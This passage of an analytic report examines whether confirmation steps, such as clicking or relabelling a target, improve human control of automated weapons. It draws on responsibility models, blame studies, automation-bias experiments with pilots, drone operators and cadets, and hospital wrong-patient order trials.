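A confirmation step also takes time, and in air defence the attacker's approach limits how much the crew has. Suppose a crew has 40 seconds to decide and each second brings an equal amount of new, independent evidence. Sensitivity then grows with the square root of the time spent watching. If it reaches 2 after 40 seconds, it reaches only about 1.7 when the crew spends ten of those seconds typing a password. With a threshold of 2, the crew then engages about 20 threats instead of 25 and still attacks 22 harmless tracks, the same number as without the password.

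Real evidence arrives less evenly than in this example. An aircraft may fly the same course for a minute and reveal nothing, then turn away in the last five seconds. The example still shows why two steps of equal length can have opposite effects. Ten seconds spent looking at a new image might raise sensitivity, while ten seconds of typing leaves the crew less time to examine the evidence they already had.

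Even a useful step can take too long. If new evidence raises the number of threats that operators correctly identify from 25 to 42, but the crew fires too late at 18 of them, it stops 24 attackers instead of the 25 it would have stopped without the step. A designer therefore needs to know both how much a step improves judgement and how often the crew can finish it in time.

### How much the operator determines

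Requiring a human action doesn't guarantee that the human affects the outcome. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure how much the human affects it. They model a weapon that detects and classifies targets by itself, with an operator who can approve or stop each attack. They use "responsibility" to mean the operator's causal contribution to the outcome, which is separate from guilt or legal liability.

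The measure uses entropy, which is the amount of uncertainty in an outcome. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has none. If Z is whether the weapon fires and Y is the software's classification, the operator's share is:

share = H(Z | Y) ÷ H(Z)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about whether the weapon will fire, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the software's classification is known. If the operator always does what the software recommends, no uncertainty remains and the share is 0. If the operator's decisions bear no relation to the classification, the share is 1.

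Douer and Meyer used signal detection theory to model a perfectly rational operator. Although the operator always made the final decision, their share of responsibility fell below 20 per cent when the software's sensitivity was more than twice their own, and was close to zero when it was more than three times their own. When both were equally good, the operator's share was about 40 to 60 per cent. When both were equally poor, it was about 60 to 80 per cent, because poor software gave the operator little to rely on.

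The share also rose when the software and the operator weighed errors differently. With software three times as sensitive as the operator, it rose from under 10 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent once their thresholds differed more than tenfold. An operator who knows that the software labels doubtful tracks as hostile has good reason to look again, however sensitive the software is.

Douer and Meyer's calculation assumes that the operator and the software observe different, uncorrelated features of the target, such as its appearance and its electronic signals. An operator who sees only the software's display can contribute less than these figures suggest. Requiring that operator to change a label adds no information, so the operator's share of responsibility stays about the same.

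The measure has two weaknesses for judging confirmation steps. First, it does not reflect the quality of the operator's contribution. If software labels half of all tracks hostile, an operator who overrides it on one track in ten, picked at random, still has a share of 47 per cent. Second, the model leaves out time. Douer and Meyer conclude that consent control and veto control can give the operator the same share, since the operator can decide either way under both. That holds only while the operator is paying attention and has time to act, because the two arrangements differ in what happens if the operator does nothing.

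### How responsible people feel

In the 2019 paper, Douer and Meyer tested the model on 60 students. The students played factory inspectors, accepting or rejecting items according to the height of a rectangle on a screen, while a red or green light showed what an automated system recommended. The experimenters set each student's sensitivity at 1 or 2.3 by changing how much the heights of good and defective items overlapped. Each student worked with two automated systems, one with a sensitivity of 1 and the other with a sensitivity of 2.3.

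| Student's sensitivity | System's sensitivity | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% |

The predictions were close except where weak students worked with a good system. Those students overruled the light too often, and their combined sensitivity of 2.0 was lower than the system's 2.3, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the light. Inviting an operator to reconsider can therefore make decisions worse when the operator has little to add.

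In a second experiment, 30 weak students worked with two systems that were equally sensitive but had different thresholds. One flagged about 80 per cent of items, and only about half of those were defective. The model predicted a human share of 73 per cent with that system, and Douer and Meyer measured 85 per cent. They measured 43 per cent with the other system.

The students also rated their own contribution on a seven-point scale. In the first experiment, weak students gave themselves 2.5 with the good system and 4.3 with the poor one. Strong students gave themselves 3.9 and 4.9. Across the six conditions in the two experiments, the average ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with the measured shares, though six averages are a small sample. The students' opinion of the system explained their ratings better than their actual contribution did.

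Every student had the same formal role and made the final choice on every item, yet their sense of responsibility varied widely with the quality of the machine. If weapons operators react the same way, they will feel less responsible for confirming a target as the software improves, regardless of the responsibility the procedure assigns them. The experiments can't show whether operators would react this way, because the students were sorting rectangles for points and nobody would have questioned them about a wrong answer.

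### Who gets the blame

People who did not make the decision may judge responsibility for it differently. In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2020) repeated the task with 30 pairs of students. One student in each pair did the task while the other watched. The students who did the task rated their own responsibility at 4.5 with a poor system and 2.5 with a good one. The observers noticed that the good system did more of the work, but their ratings fell less, from 4.2 to 3.1.

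In *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019) found a much wider gap at a cheese factory in Israel. They studied an alarm that reports when a milk tank is empty. The operator then presses a button to flush the tank with detergent, so the button is a kind of confirmation step. About once a month, a faulty sensor reports a full tank as empty, and flushing it ruins the milk.

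The alarm was right 99.975 per cent of the time. Operators estimated that their own memory of whether a tank was empty was right 90 per cent of the time. Even when an operator believed that a tank still held milk, there was a 99.8 per cent chance that the alarm was right and the tank was empty. Flushing a full tank cost about 5,040 shekels, and leaving the control room to inspect an empty one cost 750. For an operator with doubts, the expected cost was about 11 shekels for flushing and about 748 for inspecting, so the best policy was always to obey the alarm, and the model gave the operator no share in the outcome.

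The researchers then described an accident to five employees. While the shift supervisor was away, an operator had obeyed a false alarm and spoiled about 2,000 litres of milk. A control-room operator thought the person at the button bore little responsibility. The supervisor, the quality manager, the finance chief and a production worker all thought the operator was largely or fully to blame.

Five people are too few to establish a general pattern, and the critics had a point. The supervisor, who had filled that tank half an hour earlier, said that the operator could have called to ask. The model compared only flushing with a 15-minute inspection. A call would have brought in independent knowledge, and it would have been worth making whenever the operator had doubts and the call cost less than about 11 shekels. The result also depends on the prices. If flushing a full tank had cost more than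 about 440 times as much as a needless inspection, an operator with doubts should have gone to look. The harm from shooting down an airliner might well exceed the harm from waiting by more than that ratio when waiting is fairly safe, but not when waiting lets a missile hit a crowded ship.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a wider problem where the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, and this protects the technology's reputation. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

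One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water in the cooling system, when there was too little. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level that mattered, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the filters whose blockage started the accident. Newspapers nonetheless blamed human error. Asking the operators to confirm their decision would have done little good if they had used the same gauge to confirm it.

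Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people, is a less clear case of misplaced blame, because the pilots' actions did a great deal to cause the crash. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot returned control to the crew, who failed to recover from a stall. Elish accepts that the pilots had enough information to save the aircraft, but argues that years of automated flying had prepared them badly.

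Elish's cases suggest that operators are most exposed to blame straight after a dramatic accident, before anyone has examined the design. She does not claim that they always take the blame. After a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. By the time the story became public, months of inquiry had already traced the fault to the manufacturer.

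Surveys partly support her idea. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants put most of the blame on the driver, even though they recognised that the automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, participants judged a supervisor more responsible when the AI was supervised than when it was fully autonomous. A confirmation step could therefore bring blame on an operator simply by making them the person who approved the attack.

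By contrast, in *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham found no special tendency to blame the human. Across three studies that included military scenarios, the 628 participants blamed whichever party had broken a norm, person or machine. But the person and the machine in those scenarios each acted autonomously. An operator whose job is to approve a machine's proposal is in a different position, because others may see approving a bad proposal as itself breaking a norm.

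An inquiry needs a way to tell a bad decision from a reasonable one that ended badly. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) proposes scoring a past action against the best one available, given what the person knew at the time. The best action scores 1, and others score lower the further their expected value falls below the best. The idea is sound, but the score depends on the units used. For example, a needless inspection of a milk tank scores practically zero when value is measured in shekels, but 0.47 when it is measured in thousands of shekels. Any such scoring also requires a record of what was on the operator's screen.

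### Whether accountability makes operators careful

Defenders of confirmation steps can reply that operators take more care when they know they will have to answer for a decision. On this view, a formal step is useful even if it adds no evidence, because a named person will examine the existing evidence more closely. That could raise sensitivity as well as the threshold, particularly for an operator who would otherwise have approved the attack without checking it.

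Some evidence suggests that working with a machine does not in itself weaken a person's sense of responsibility. Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, had people make joint decisions about dividing money, either with another person or with a machine. The type of partner made no difference to how responsible or guilty they felt. But the study compared two kinds of partner, so it does not show that people who share a decision with a machine feel as responsible as people who decide alone.

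The reply also treats being accountable and feeling responsible as the same thing. *Check the box!*, a study of automated aids in hiring, distinguishes the two. Accountability is the obligation to explain and justify a decision, while responsibility is closer to a duty to carry out a task, and people can take it on for themselves. A procedure can impose accountability by recording a name, but it can't ensure that the person takes responsibility for the judgement. The student inspectors' sense of responsibility varied even though their formal role stayed the same.

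Accountability may also push an operator towards the wrong decision. In a study reported in *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, participants considered a drone pilot who could launch a strike that endangered a child or cancel it and risk a terrorist attack. They held the pilot far more responsible for cancelling than for launching. An operator who expects that reaction has a reason to confirm a doubtful target. After a notorious attack on an airliner, the same operator might instead fear being blamed for firing and hesitate over a real threat. Fear of blame moves the threshold towards the error that seems easier to defend, which may not be the less harmful one.

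The argument from accountability is strongest where the operator has independent evidence, enough time to examine it and real freedom to refuse. Without these, an operator who wants to be careful cannot be. The argument may also direct attention to the wrong person. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) distinguishes direct control, such as an operator's power to override a machine, from indirect control, which comes from design and testing that give people grounds to trust it. When software assigns the identity labels, someone has already chosen its threshold. In the example of 1,000 tracks, the software wrongly labels 151 harmless tracks as hostile at a threshold of 1 and 22 at a threshold of 2, before any operator reaches the confirmation step.

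## Experiments on people confirming targets

The calculations above mostly assume an operator who weighs evidence consistently and knows how good the software is. Experiments can test how people respond when a machine proposes an action and needs their approval. The closest equivalent to a confirmation step comes from airline cockpits.

### Pilots approving an automated plan

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Under this form of consent control, the aircraft's automation proposed how to carry out the instructions, and the pilots could refuse or intervene. Every descent contained a conflict that should have made the pilot object, but the pilots often failed to notice it, especially under time pressure, and so let the actions proceed.

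How well pilots detected a conflict depended on its type. *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) defines a goal conflict as one in which the instruction itself is wrong, such as an order to descend to an altitude above the aircraft's current one. In an implementation conflict, the instruction is sound, but the automation does less than the pilot expects, does more, or does the task in an unwanted way. Pilots were particularly poor at detecting implementation conflicts, and were most likely to miss one when the automation did more than they expected.

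A weapons operator could face the same difficulty. Suppose software proposes an attack on one track and also assigns a second missile to the aircraft beside it. The operator reads the prompt, agrees that the first track is hostile and approves, but nothing in that check leads the operator to look for a second missile.

Olson's 2001 review, *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, helps explain why people miss extra actions. Pilots in highly automated cockpits have largely stopped scanning all their instruments. Instead, they check the readings that should change if the system is doing what they asked. They can then notice when a requested action fails to happen, but they easily miss one that nobody requested. For example, some flight computers delete all the altitude restrictions on a descent when the pilot selects a different runway. Pilots don't expect the deletion,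 so they often don't look for it.

Someone asked to confirm a hostile label may search in the same way, for the features that a hostile aircraft should have. An airliner that is off its route and flying towards a defended port has several of them. The operator would find these features and confirm the wrong label with more confidence than before.

Olson also describes a simulator study in which pilots could detect an error only from one page of the flight computer. Nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened that page still missed the error, because the page was full of similar-looking numbers. The most promising kind of confirmation step brings up the evidence when the operator changes a label, but the operator could still miss the part that matters. Designers would therefore have to test how the evidence is laid out as well as the step itself.

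Olson's 1999 dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, reported that pilots missed more conflicts when they trusted air traffic control highly, and also when they trusted the automation little. The first result makes sense because a pilot who trusts the controller has less reason to question an instruction. The second is odd, since distrust should make people look harder. If the second result also holds for weapons crews, warning them not to trust their software would be a poor substitute for showing them what the software is about to do.

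These pilots were professionals using a familiar type of aircraft, so inexperience does not explain their failures. But they were approving flight paths, and nobody was attacking them. Conflicts also appeared in every descent, whereas a weapons crew might go months without seeing a wrong proposal and might then be less likely to notice one. The experiment shows that consent lets many errors through, but because all the pilots worked under consent control, it can't show how many more would have got through if the automation had acted without approval.

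### Firing a weapon or vetoing the shot

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared consent with veto control in 2002, using simulated drones. *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, by Cummings and Mitchell, summarises that study and a later one by the same group. In both, people supervised up to four drones at once. Consent control had significant advantages over manual control, but the comparison with veto control was inconclusive. Consent gave the best performance and awareness of the situation in the first study, while the later one found no difference. Cummings and Mitchell also point out that the studies did not separate the level of automation by task, so a benefit might have come from automating the flying, the navigation or the mission itself.

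Cummings and Mitchell therefore kept the flying and navigation the same for everyone and changed only the help that operators received with the mission. Twelve people, a mixture of students, reserve officer trainees and active-duty personnel, each supervised four simulated drones sent to destroy air defences. They had 90 to 120 minutes of training and then two 30-minute sessions. The software supported them at one of four levels:

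- a text table of targets and times
- a coloured timeline with the same information
- the timeline with warnings of busy periods and suggestions for avoiding them
- the timeline with automatic arming and firing, which the operator could veto

At the first three levels, the operator armed and fired each weapon in separate actions. At the fourth level, a box appeared up to 30 seconds before each arming or firing, and the drone went ahead unless the operator stopped it. The software fired once the drone was at its assigned target, with its weapon armed, inside the scheduled time window. It did not check whether the target was still a proper one to attack. The mission orders could change during a session, and the operator had to notice when a planned shot had become wrong.

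*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), the full report of the experiment, found that veto control gave the best results on several measures but also led to more cases in which a drone destroyed a friendly target. This trade-off is expected when the default changes from holding fire to firing.

The result is only modest evidence. Twelve people did two sessions each, and those 24 sessions were spread over four levels of support and two paces of work, so each combination had about three. One careless participant could have produced much of the difference. The experiment also didn't test consent control in the strict sense, because at the lower levels of support people armed and fired on their own initiative. It compared doing the job oneself with watching a machine do it, and results with an approval prompt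 might fall anywhere between the two.

Mitchell and colleagues also divided the time that drones spent waiting for the operator into time while the operator dealt with a drone, time while a drone queued behind others, and time lost because the operator had not noticed that a drone needed attention. The last of these was the largest. For someone supervising several weapons, most of the delay may therefore come from noticing that a decision is due, so removing a confirming action would save little time. For an air defence operator who is already watching one incoming track, the confirming step accounts for most of the delay.

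The third level of support, which gave warnings and suggestions, produced the worst performance. Mitchell and colleagues attribute this to the display showing predicted problems far ahead, which tempted people to rearrange the whole schedule for all four drones when they only needed to fix the next few minutes. Extra information on a screen, including evidence shown at a confirmation step, can distract people from the decision at hand.

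### Choosing with a recommendation on the page

Cummings also studied a version of the Tomahawk cruise missile that operators can redirect in flight. When a new target appears, someone has to decide which missile in the air to send to it. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested whether a recommendation from the computer would help. After about an hour and a half of training, 64 engineering undergraduates circled their answers on a printed table of missiles and targets. Each student did one problem without recommendations and one with them, shown as circles that were blacker for a better fit.

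Half the students had received a piece of intelligence that the computer's formula could not take into account and that made its recommendation wrong. A student who combined the two sources would have rejected the computer's choice.

The students decided significantly faster with a recommendation, but they were not significantly more accurate overall. They made more errors when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right, but didn't take any longer to decide. This suggests that not many of them stopped to check when the recommendation conflicted with the intelligence.

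The difference in accuracy might also have arisen because students with a wrong recommendation had a harder problem. They had an extra fact to fit in, and some of them might have got it wrong without any recommendation. Cummings and Guerlain accept that their test does not establish cause and effect. The students were also choosing a missile for a target that somebody else had already identified, so the experiment did not test whether they could recognise an airliner or a friendly jet.

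Cummings and Guerlain responded by removing the computer's choice of missile rather than adding a prompt to confirm it. Their next prototype listed the missiles that could reach the target and left the operator to pick one. They cite a study that supports this approach, in which Sarter and Schroeder (2001) found that pilots dealing with ice on the aircraft did better with an automated adviser than without one when its advice was right, and worse when its advice was wrong. Sarter and Schroeder recommended that an aid that is not perfectly reliable should display the situation without telling the pilot what to do. Applied to a weapon, this would mean showing the operator the track's route, height and IFF replies before, or instead of, the word "hostile".

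Removing the label is not always practical, so other researchers have asked whether it helps to tell people how an aid can fail. Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), in *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*, had students look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs with the help of an automated detector. The students trusted it at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless they had been told why it might err. The explanation increased their reliance on the detector whether or not that reliance was warranted.

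Reliability figures seem to work better than explanations. In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) gave 24 people a simulated aid with the same weakness as IFF, because it recognised friendly soldiers by their transponders and called everyone else "unknown". They varied the aid's reliability and told half the participants how reliable it was. Those participants adjusted their threshold for treating a target as hostile more appropriately than the others did. A confirmation step could show a reliability figure beside the label, but someone would have to know the figure for the current battle, where the mix of enemies, friends and civilians may be very different from the mix in the tests.

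### Hearing a robot disagree

In a more recent experiment, people entered a target's label twice. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed participants eight greyscale pictures of places one after another, each for about two-thirds of a second. A symbol on each picture marked the people there as enemies or as civilian allies. Participants then saw one of the pictures again without its symbol and had to say which symbol had been on it.

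A robot then gave its opinion. It had introduced itself as able to process images but fallible, and had told participants that the final decision was theirs. Its answers were in fact random, so it disagreed with the participant half the time, regardless of who was right. The participant labelled the target again and then decided whether to fire a missile. Each participant did this 12 times and never learned which answers were correct.

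| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, in a laboratory | 423, online |
| Correct first labels | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Labels reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct labels after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Firing decisions reversed when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

People almost never changed their answer when the robot agreed with them. In the second experiment, Holbrook and colleagues compared a humanoid robot, a talking machine and a plain machine that answered in a text box. The machine's appearance made little difference. Even with the text box, people reversed 65.1 per cent of their labels when the machine disagreed.

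As in a demanding confirmation step, participants formed their own view first, had to enter a label a second time, and decided separately whether to fire. The second label and the firing decision each gave them a chance to resist the robot, but in most cases they used neither, and the firing decision mostly followed the second label.

Participants had some reason to change their answers when the robot disagreed. On average they were only about 55 per cent confident in their first answers, with those who kept them at about 66 per cent and those who changed them at about 49 per cent. In the second experiment, they also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Anyone who is 55 per cent sure, and believes a partner is right more often than that, should change their answer when the partner disagrees. The participants' mistake was to trust the robot without evidence.

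The participants also had only their memory to check against, because the symbol that determined the correct label had disappeared by the time the robot spoke. Looking again at the picture without the symbol could not reveal a mistake. Entering the label a second time gave them no protection, as theory predicts for a repeated check without new evidence.

Participants were also reluctant to kill. Those who first chose "ally" were less likely to change their answer than those who first chose "enemy". In combat, that caution would spare some civilians and let some attackers through, but it might not persist in real danger, since no target in the experiment could hurt the participants. Holbrook and colleagues say the task was not meant to model how armed forces identify targets.

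### Cadets and civilians

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) used a task that gave participants more evidence. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they completed ten more with parts of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds for each round.

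In most rounds, participants then received advice from what they believed was either an AI or a human analyst. The experimenters described the adviser as thoroughly tested or as still in testing. Half the advice was wrong. Participants saw a reminder of their first answer and either confirmed or changed it. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least background in AI tended to be wary of it, people who knew a little relied on it too much, and those who knew the most were better judges of when to follow it.

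The original survey did not include soldiers. In 2025 Kahn and Horowitz repeated the task with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with the 702 survey respondents who were of similar age and had attended university. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the cadets were less easily misled. In the easier rounds, where the visible features were enough to determine the answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of cases, compared with 9.0 per cent for the civilians.

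Those percentages are small partly because they include the rounds in which the AI was right. For the rounds in which it was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimate 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the civilians, after adjusting for differences between the two groups. Even these figures understate the risk, since they include rounds in which the person had no right answer to give up. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right and the civilians 52 per cent. If their first answers in the later rounds were about as accurate, the cadets gave up roughly one right answer in nine when the AI contradicted it, and the civilians one in three.

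With two possible answers, 52 per cent is little better than guessing. A civilian who could not tell the aircraft apart had no strong reason to prefer their own answer to the AI's. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues allowed for practice scores, but it is still hard to say how much of it comes from military training and how much from skill at the task. The groups differed in other ways too. The civilians came from nine countries and answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, while the cadets answered three years later. Fewer than half of the cadets invited took part.

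The cadets rightly considered how well the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as thoroughly tested as for one still in testing, and whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference. The matched civilians hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. These results fit the finding of Wang, Jamieson and Hollands that people use a machine's label better when they know how reliable it is.

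Kahn and colleagues also conclude that cadets and civilians alike were far more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. They count correct AI advice as rejected in about 45 per cent of the easier rounds. That figure is hard to accept at face value because only about half of those rounds contained correct advice, so both groups would have had to reject about nine in ten correct recommendations. The count appears to include people who had already given the right answer and so had nothing to change. The evidence that cadets reject good advice is therefore weaker than the evidence that they resist bad advice.

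The cadets reversed their answers much less often than Holbrook's participants, who reversed most of theirs. The people, the advisers and the tasks all differed, so the cause is uncertain. One likely cause is that the cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide to its features, while Holbrook's participants had to rely on memory. If so, a confirmation step protects against a machine's errors to the extent that it lets the operator check the machine's answer against evidence.

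Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence of automation bias in a military population, although the twelve drone operators in Cummings and Mitchell's study included some active-duty personnel. Unlike serving air defence crews, the cadets had no mission, no commander waiting for an answer and no fatigue, and they earned a little course credit for taking part. Kahn and colleagues call for similar experiments with non-commissioned officers and with officers later in their careers, but no such experiment on serving operators appears to be public yet.

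The cadets also did not work with a real AI. The experimenters decided in advance when the advice would be wrong, as Holbrook's team did with the robot. An adviser that is wrong half the time differs greatly from software that is nearly always right and fails on the few cases that also confuse people. A review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies. Crews who have seen software perform well for months may therefore follow a wrong label more readily than the cadets did.

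### The comparison nobody has made

None of these experiments varied the confirmation step. The table lists what people had to do in five of them and what the researchers changed.

| Experiment | What the person had to do | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|
| Olson and Sarter (2001) | Allow or refuse the automation's plan | Type of conflict, time pressure, display |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Arm and fire, or veto | Level of automation, pace of work |
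| Cummings and Guerlain | Choose a missile | Whether there was a recommendation, and whether it was right |
| Holbrook and colleagues | Label the target again, then decide whether to fire | Whether the robot agreed, and what it was like |
| Kahn and colleagues | Confirm or change the label | Source, stated testing and correctness of the advice |

No published experiment seems to have compared operators who confirm a target with a single click to operators who must change its label from "unknown" to "hostile", with everything else the same. The drone experiment comes closest because it changed what had to happen before a weapon fired, but it changed who armed the weapon, who fired it and what happened by default all at once. Relabelling may make people think harder than clicking, but for weapons only argument supports that claim.

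The missing experiment would be fairly simple, with five groups of operators seeing the same tracks and machine labels, some of the labels wrong. The first group would fire directly, the second would click to confirm before firing, and the third would have to relabel the track first. The fourth would relabel it with the sensor evidence on screen, and the fifth would only wait for as long as relabelling takes. Comparing the third and fifth groups would separate the effect of relabelling from the effect of the delay, and comparing the third and fourth would show the effect of displaying the evidence. The researchers would have to count missed threats as well as false engagements, because otherwise a step that only made people hesitate would look like a success.

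The size of an experiment on a confirmation step would depend on how often operators make the error. If they follow a wrong label 8 per cent of the time, about the cadets' rate, and the step halves that, researchers would need around 550 wrongly labelled tracks in each group to have a good chance of detecting the change by the usual statistical standards. A few dozen crews in a simulator could provide that many, though the experiment would need somewhat more because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other.

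Slips, the errors that a confirmation step seems best suited to catch, are much harder to study. None of the experiments was designed to count them, and most gave participants one target at a time, which leaves no neighbouring track to select by accident. If an operator selects the wrong track once in a thousand attempts, an experiment would need about 47,000 attempts in each group to show that a step halves the rate.

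## Trials of confirmation steps in medicine and computing

Researchers in hospitals have randomly assigned doctors to different confirmation steps before an order, an experiment nobody can run on crews in real attacks. These experiments were large enough to count slips because doctors enter millions of orders for drugs and tests on computers that log every one. The researchers wanted to prevent doctors from entering orders for the wrong patient, an error that resembles selecting the wrong track.

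### Retyping the patient's identity

To find wrong-patient orders, Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues searched hospital logs for orders that a doctor placed, soon cancelled and then placed again for a different patient (*Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, 2013). Of 223 such events, 170 were real wrong-patient orders. By this measure, staff at four hospitals placed about 5,200 orders for the wrong patient in 2009. Columbia University's *Our Impact*, a summary of the group's research, gives the rate as 58 per 100,000 orders. Voluntary reports had suggested about nine such errors a year in an average hospital. An armed force that relies on operators to report their own near misses may undercount them just as badly.

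The trial that followed ran from December 2010 to June 2011, covering 4,028 doctors and other staff and about 900,000 ordering sessions. One group ordered as usual. A second group saw a box with the patient's name, sex and age when they opened the order screen, and had to click once to confirm the patient's identity. A third group had to type the patient's initials, sex and age before they could reach the order screen.

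The click reduced the odds of a wrong-patient order by 16 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 2 to 28), and retyping reduced them by 40 per cent (29 to 50). Retyping added 6.6 seconds to each session, far longer than a click takes.

The measure counts only errors that somebody noticed and corrected within about 20 minutes. The trial therefore shows that both steps made people notice errors sooner, but not how often the steps prevented a patient from receiving the wrong drug. Noticing sooner would matter more to a missile crew than to a doctor, who can still cancel an order minutes later.

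Retyping a patient's details is the closest parallel in medicine to relabelling a target, since both require a person to enter something about the patient or target before acting. A doctor who means to treat Mrs Adams but has Mr Brown's record open will type initials and an age that do not match the record. However, "hostile" is the same word for every target, so an operator who means to fire on a missile but has selected the friendly jet beside it can label the jet hostile without producing any mismatch.

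A closer copy of the hospital step would ask for something specific to the intended target, such as its height or the last digits of its track number. The operator would have to know this from somewhere other than the selected track's window. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) describes a prompt that lacked this safeguard. Doctors had to type the patient's initials and year of birth, but the prompt covered only about three-quarters of the screen and left the patient's details visible behind it. A doctor could copy them without thinking about who the patient was.

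Wrong-patient orders still fell by 35 per cent in eight weeks. Staff said the prompt often made them notice the wrong patient before they typed anything, which suggests that part of the benefit came from the interruption alone. The step took 6.2 seconds at first and 4.0 seconds for people who knew the system. In early testing, some orders went through with no prompt, and a doctor who gave the wrong identity could be locked out of ordering for that patient for the rest of the visit. A similar lockout in a weapon would leave an operator who had made one typing error unable to fire on a real attacker.

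Instead of requiring typing, five emergency departments in New York made doctors wait at least 2.5 seconds before they could confirm the patient's identity. According to NEJM Journal Watch, wrong-patient orders fell from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000, and preventing each error took 1.5 hours of doctors' time. The emergency department projects compared results before and after a change, so other changes could have contributed to the fall. Still, the results suggest that a pause with a question can achieve much of what typing achieves.

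The time a confirmation step takes for each error it prevents depends heavily on how rare the error is. Suppose doctors choose the wrong patient in one session per 1,000. A step that adds 6.6 seconds to each session and prevents 40 per cent of these errors then takes about four and a half hours of work per error prevented. If the error is ten times rarer, it takes about 46 hours. Hospitals can weigh those hours against the harm to patients. An air defence crew has to complete the step during an attack, when it may have no seconds to spare.

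These trials concern errors people make when they know whom they mean. Garrod, Fox and Rutter (2023), in *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry*, cite a finding that interruptions cause over 80 per cent of wrong-patient orders, while about 10 per cent come from selecting a neighbouring item on a list. Typically, a doctor opens another record to answer a colleague's question and then enters the next order there. Asking for the patient's identity works because the doctor already has the right answer in mind. It would not help a doctor who has misdiagnosed the right patient, an error comparable to mistaking an airliner for a fighter.

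*Indication alerts* ask a doctor for a diagnosis when the drug ordered fits none on the patient's record. Lambert (2022) reports that the alerts prompted doctors to add many more diagnoses. Orders of the wrong drug declined, but orders for the wrong patient, which the alerts might also have been expected to catch, did not change significantly. Requiring an operator to give a reason for a "hostile" label might similarly improve the reasoning about a track without revealing that it is the wrong track.

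### Evidence without an added step

A photograph of the patient can be as effective as a prompt. Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, studied 2.6 million orders in a Boston emergency department. Some patients' records showed a photograph at the top of the screen, which doctors did not have to click or type anything to confirm. Doctors made 133 wrong-patient orders per 100,000 with a photograph and 186 without. After adjustment, the odds of a wrong-patient order were 43 per cent lower with a photograph. This difference was larger than the unadjusted one because staff photographed the sickest patients less often, and those patients had fewer wrong-patient orders for other reasons. The photographs were not assigned at random, so other differences between the patients may still have affected the result.

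Adelman later led a study that compared a patient's photograph in the banner, a photograph in a pop-up that doctors had to click, and both together. AHRQ's *Displaying Patient Photos in Medical Records Reduces Errors, Improves Patient Safety* reports that all three reduced errors compared with no photograph, and that the banner and the pop-up did not differ significantly. Adelman concluded that adding the pop-up was probably not worth the extra burden on doctors' attention.

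| Step | Time added | Fall in wrong-patient orders | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click to confirm identity | One click | 16% | Randomised |
| Retype initials, sex and age | 6.6 seconds | 40% | Randomised |
| Retype initials and year of birth | 4.0 to 6.2 seconds | 35% | Before and after |
| Confirm identity after a pause | At least 2.5 seconds | 30% | Before and after |
| Photograph in the banner | None | 28% (43% adjusted) | Orders with and without |

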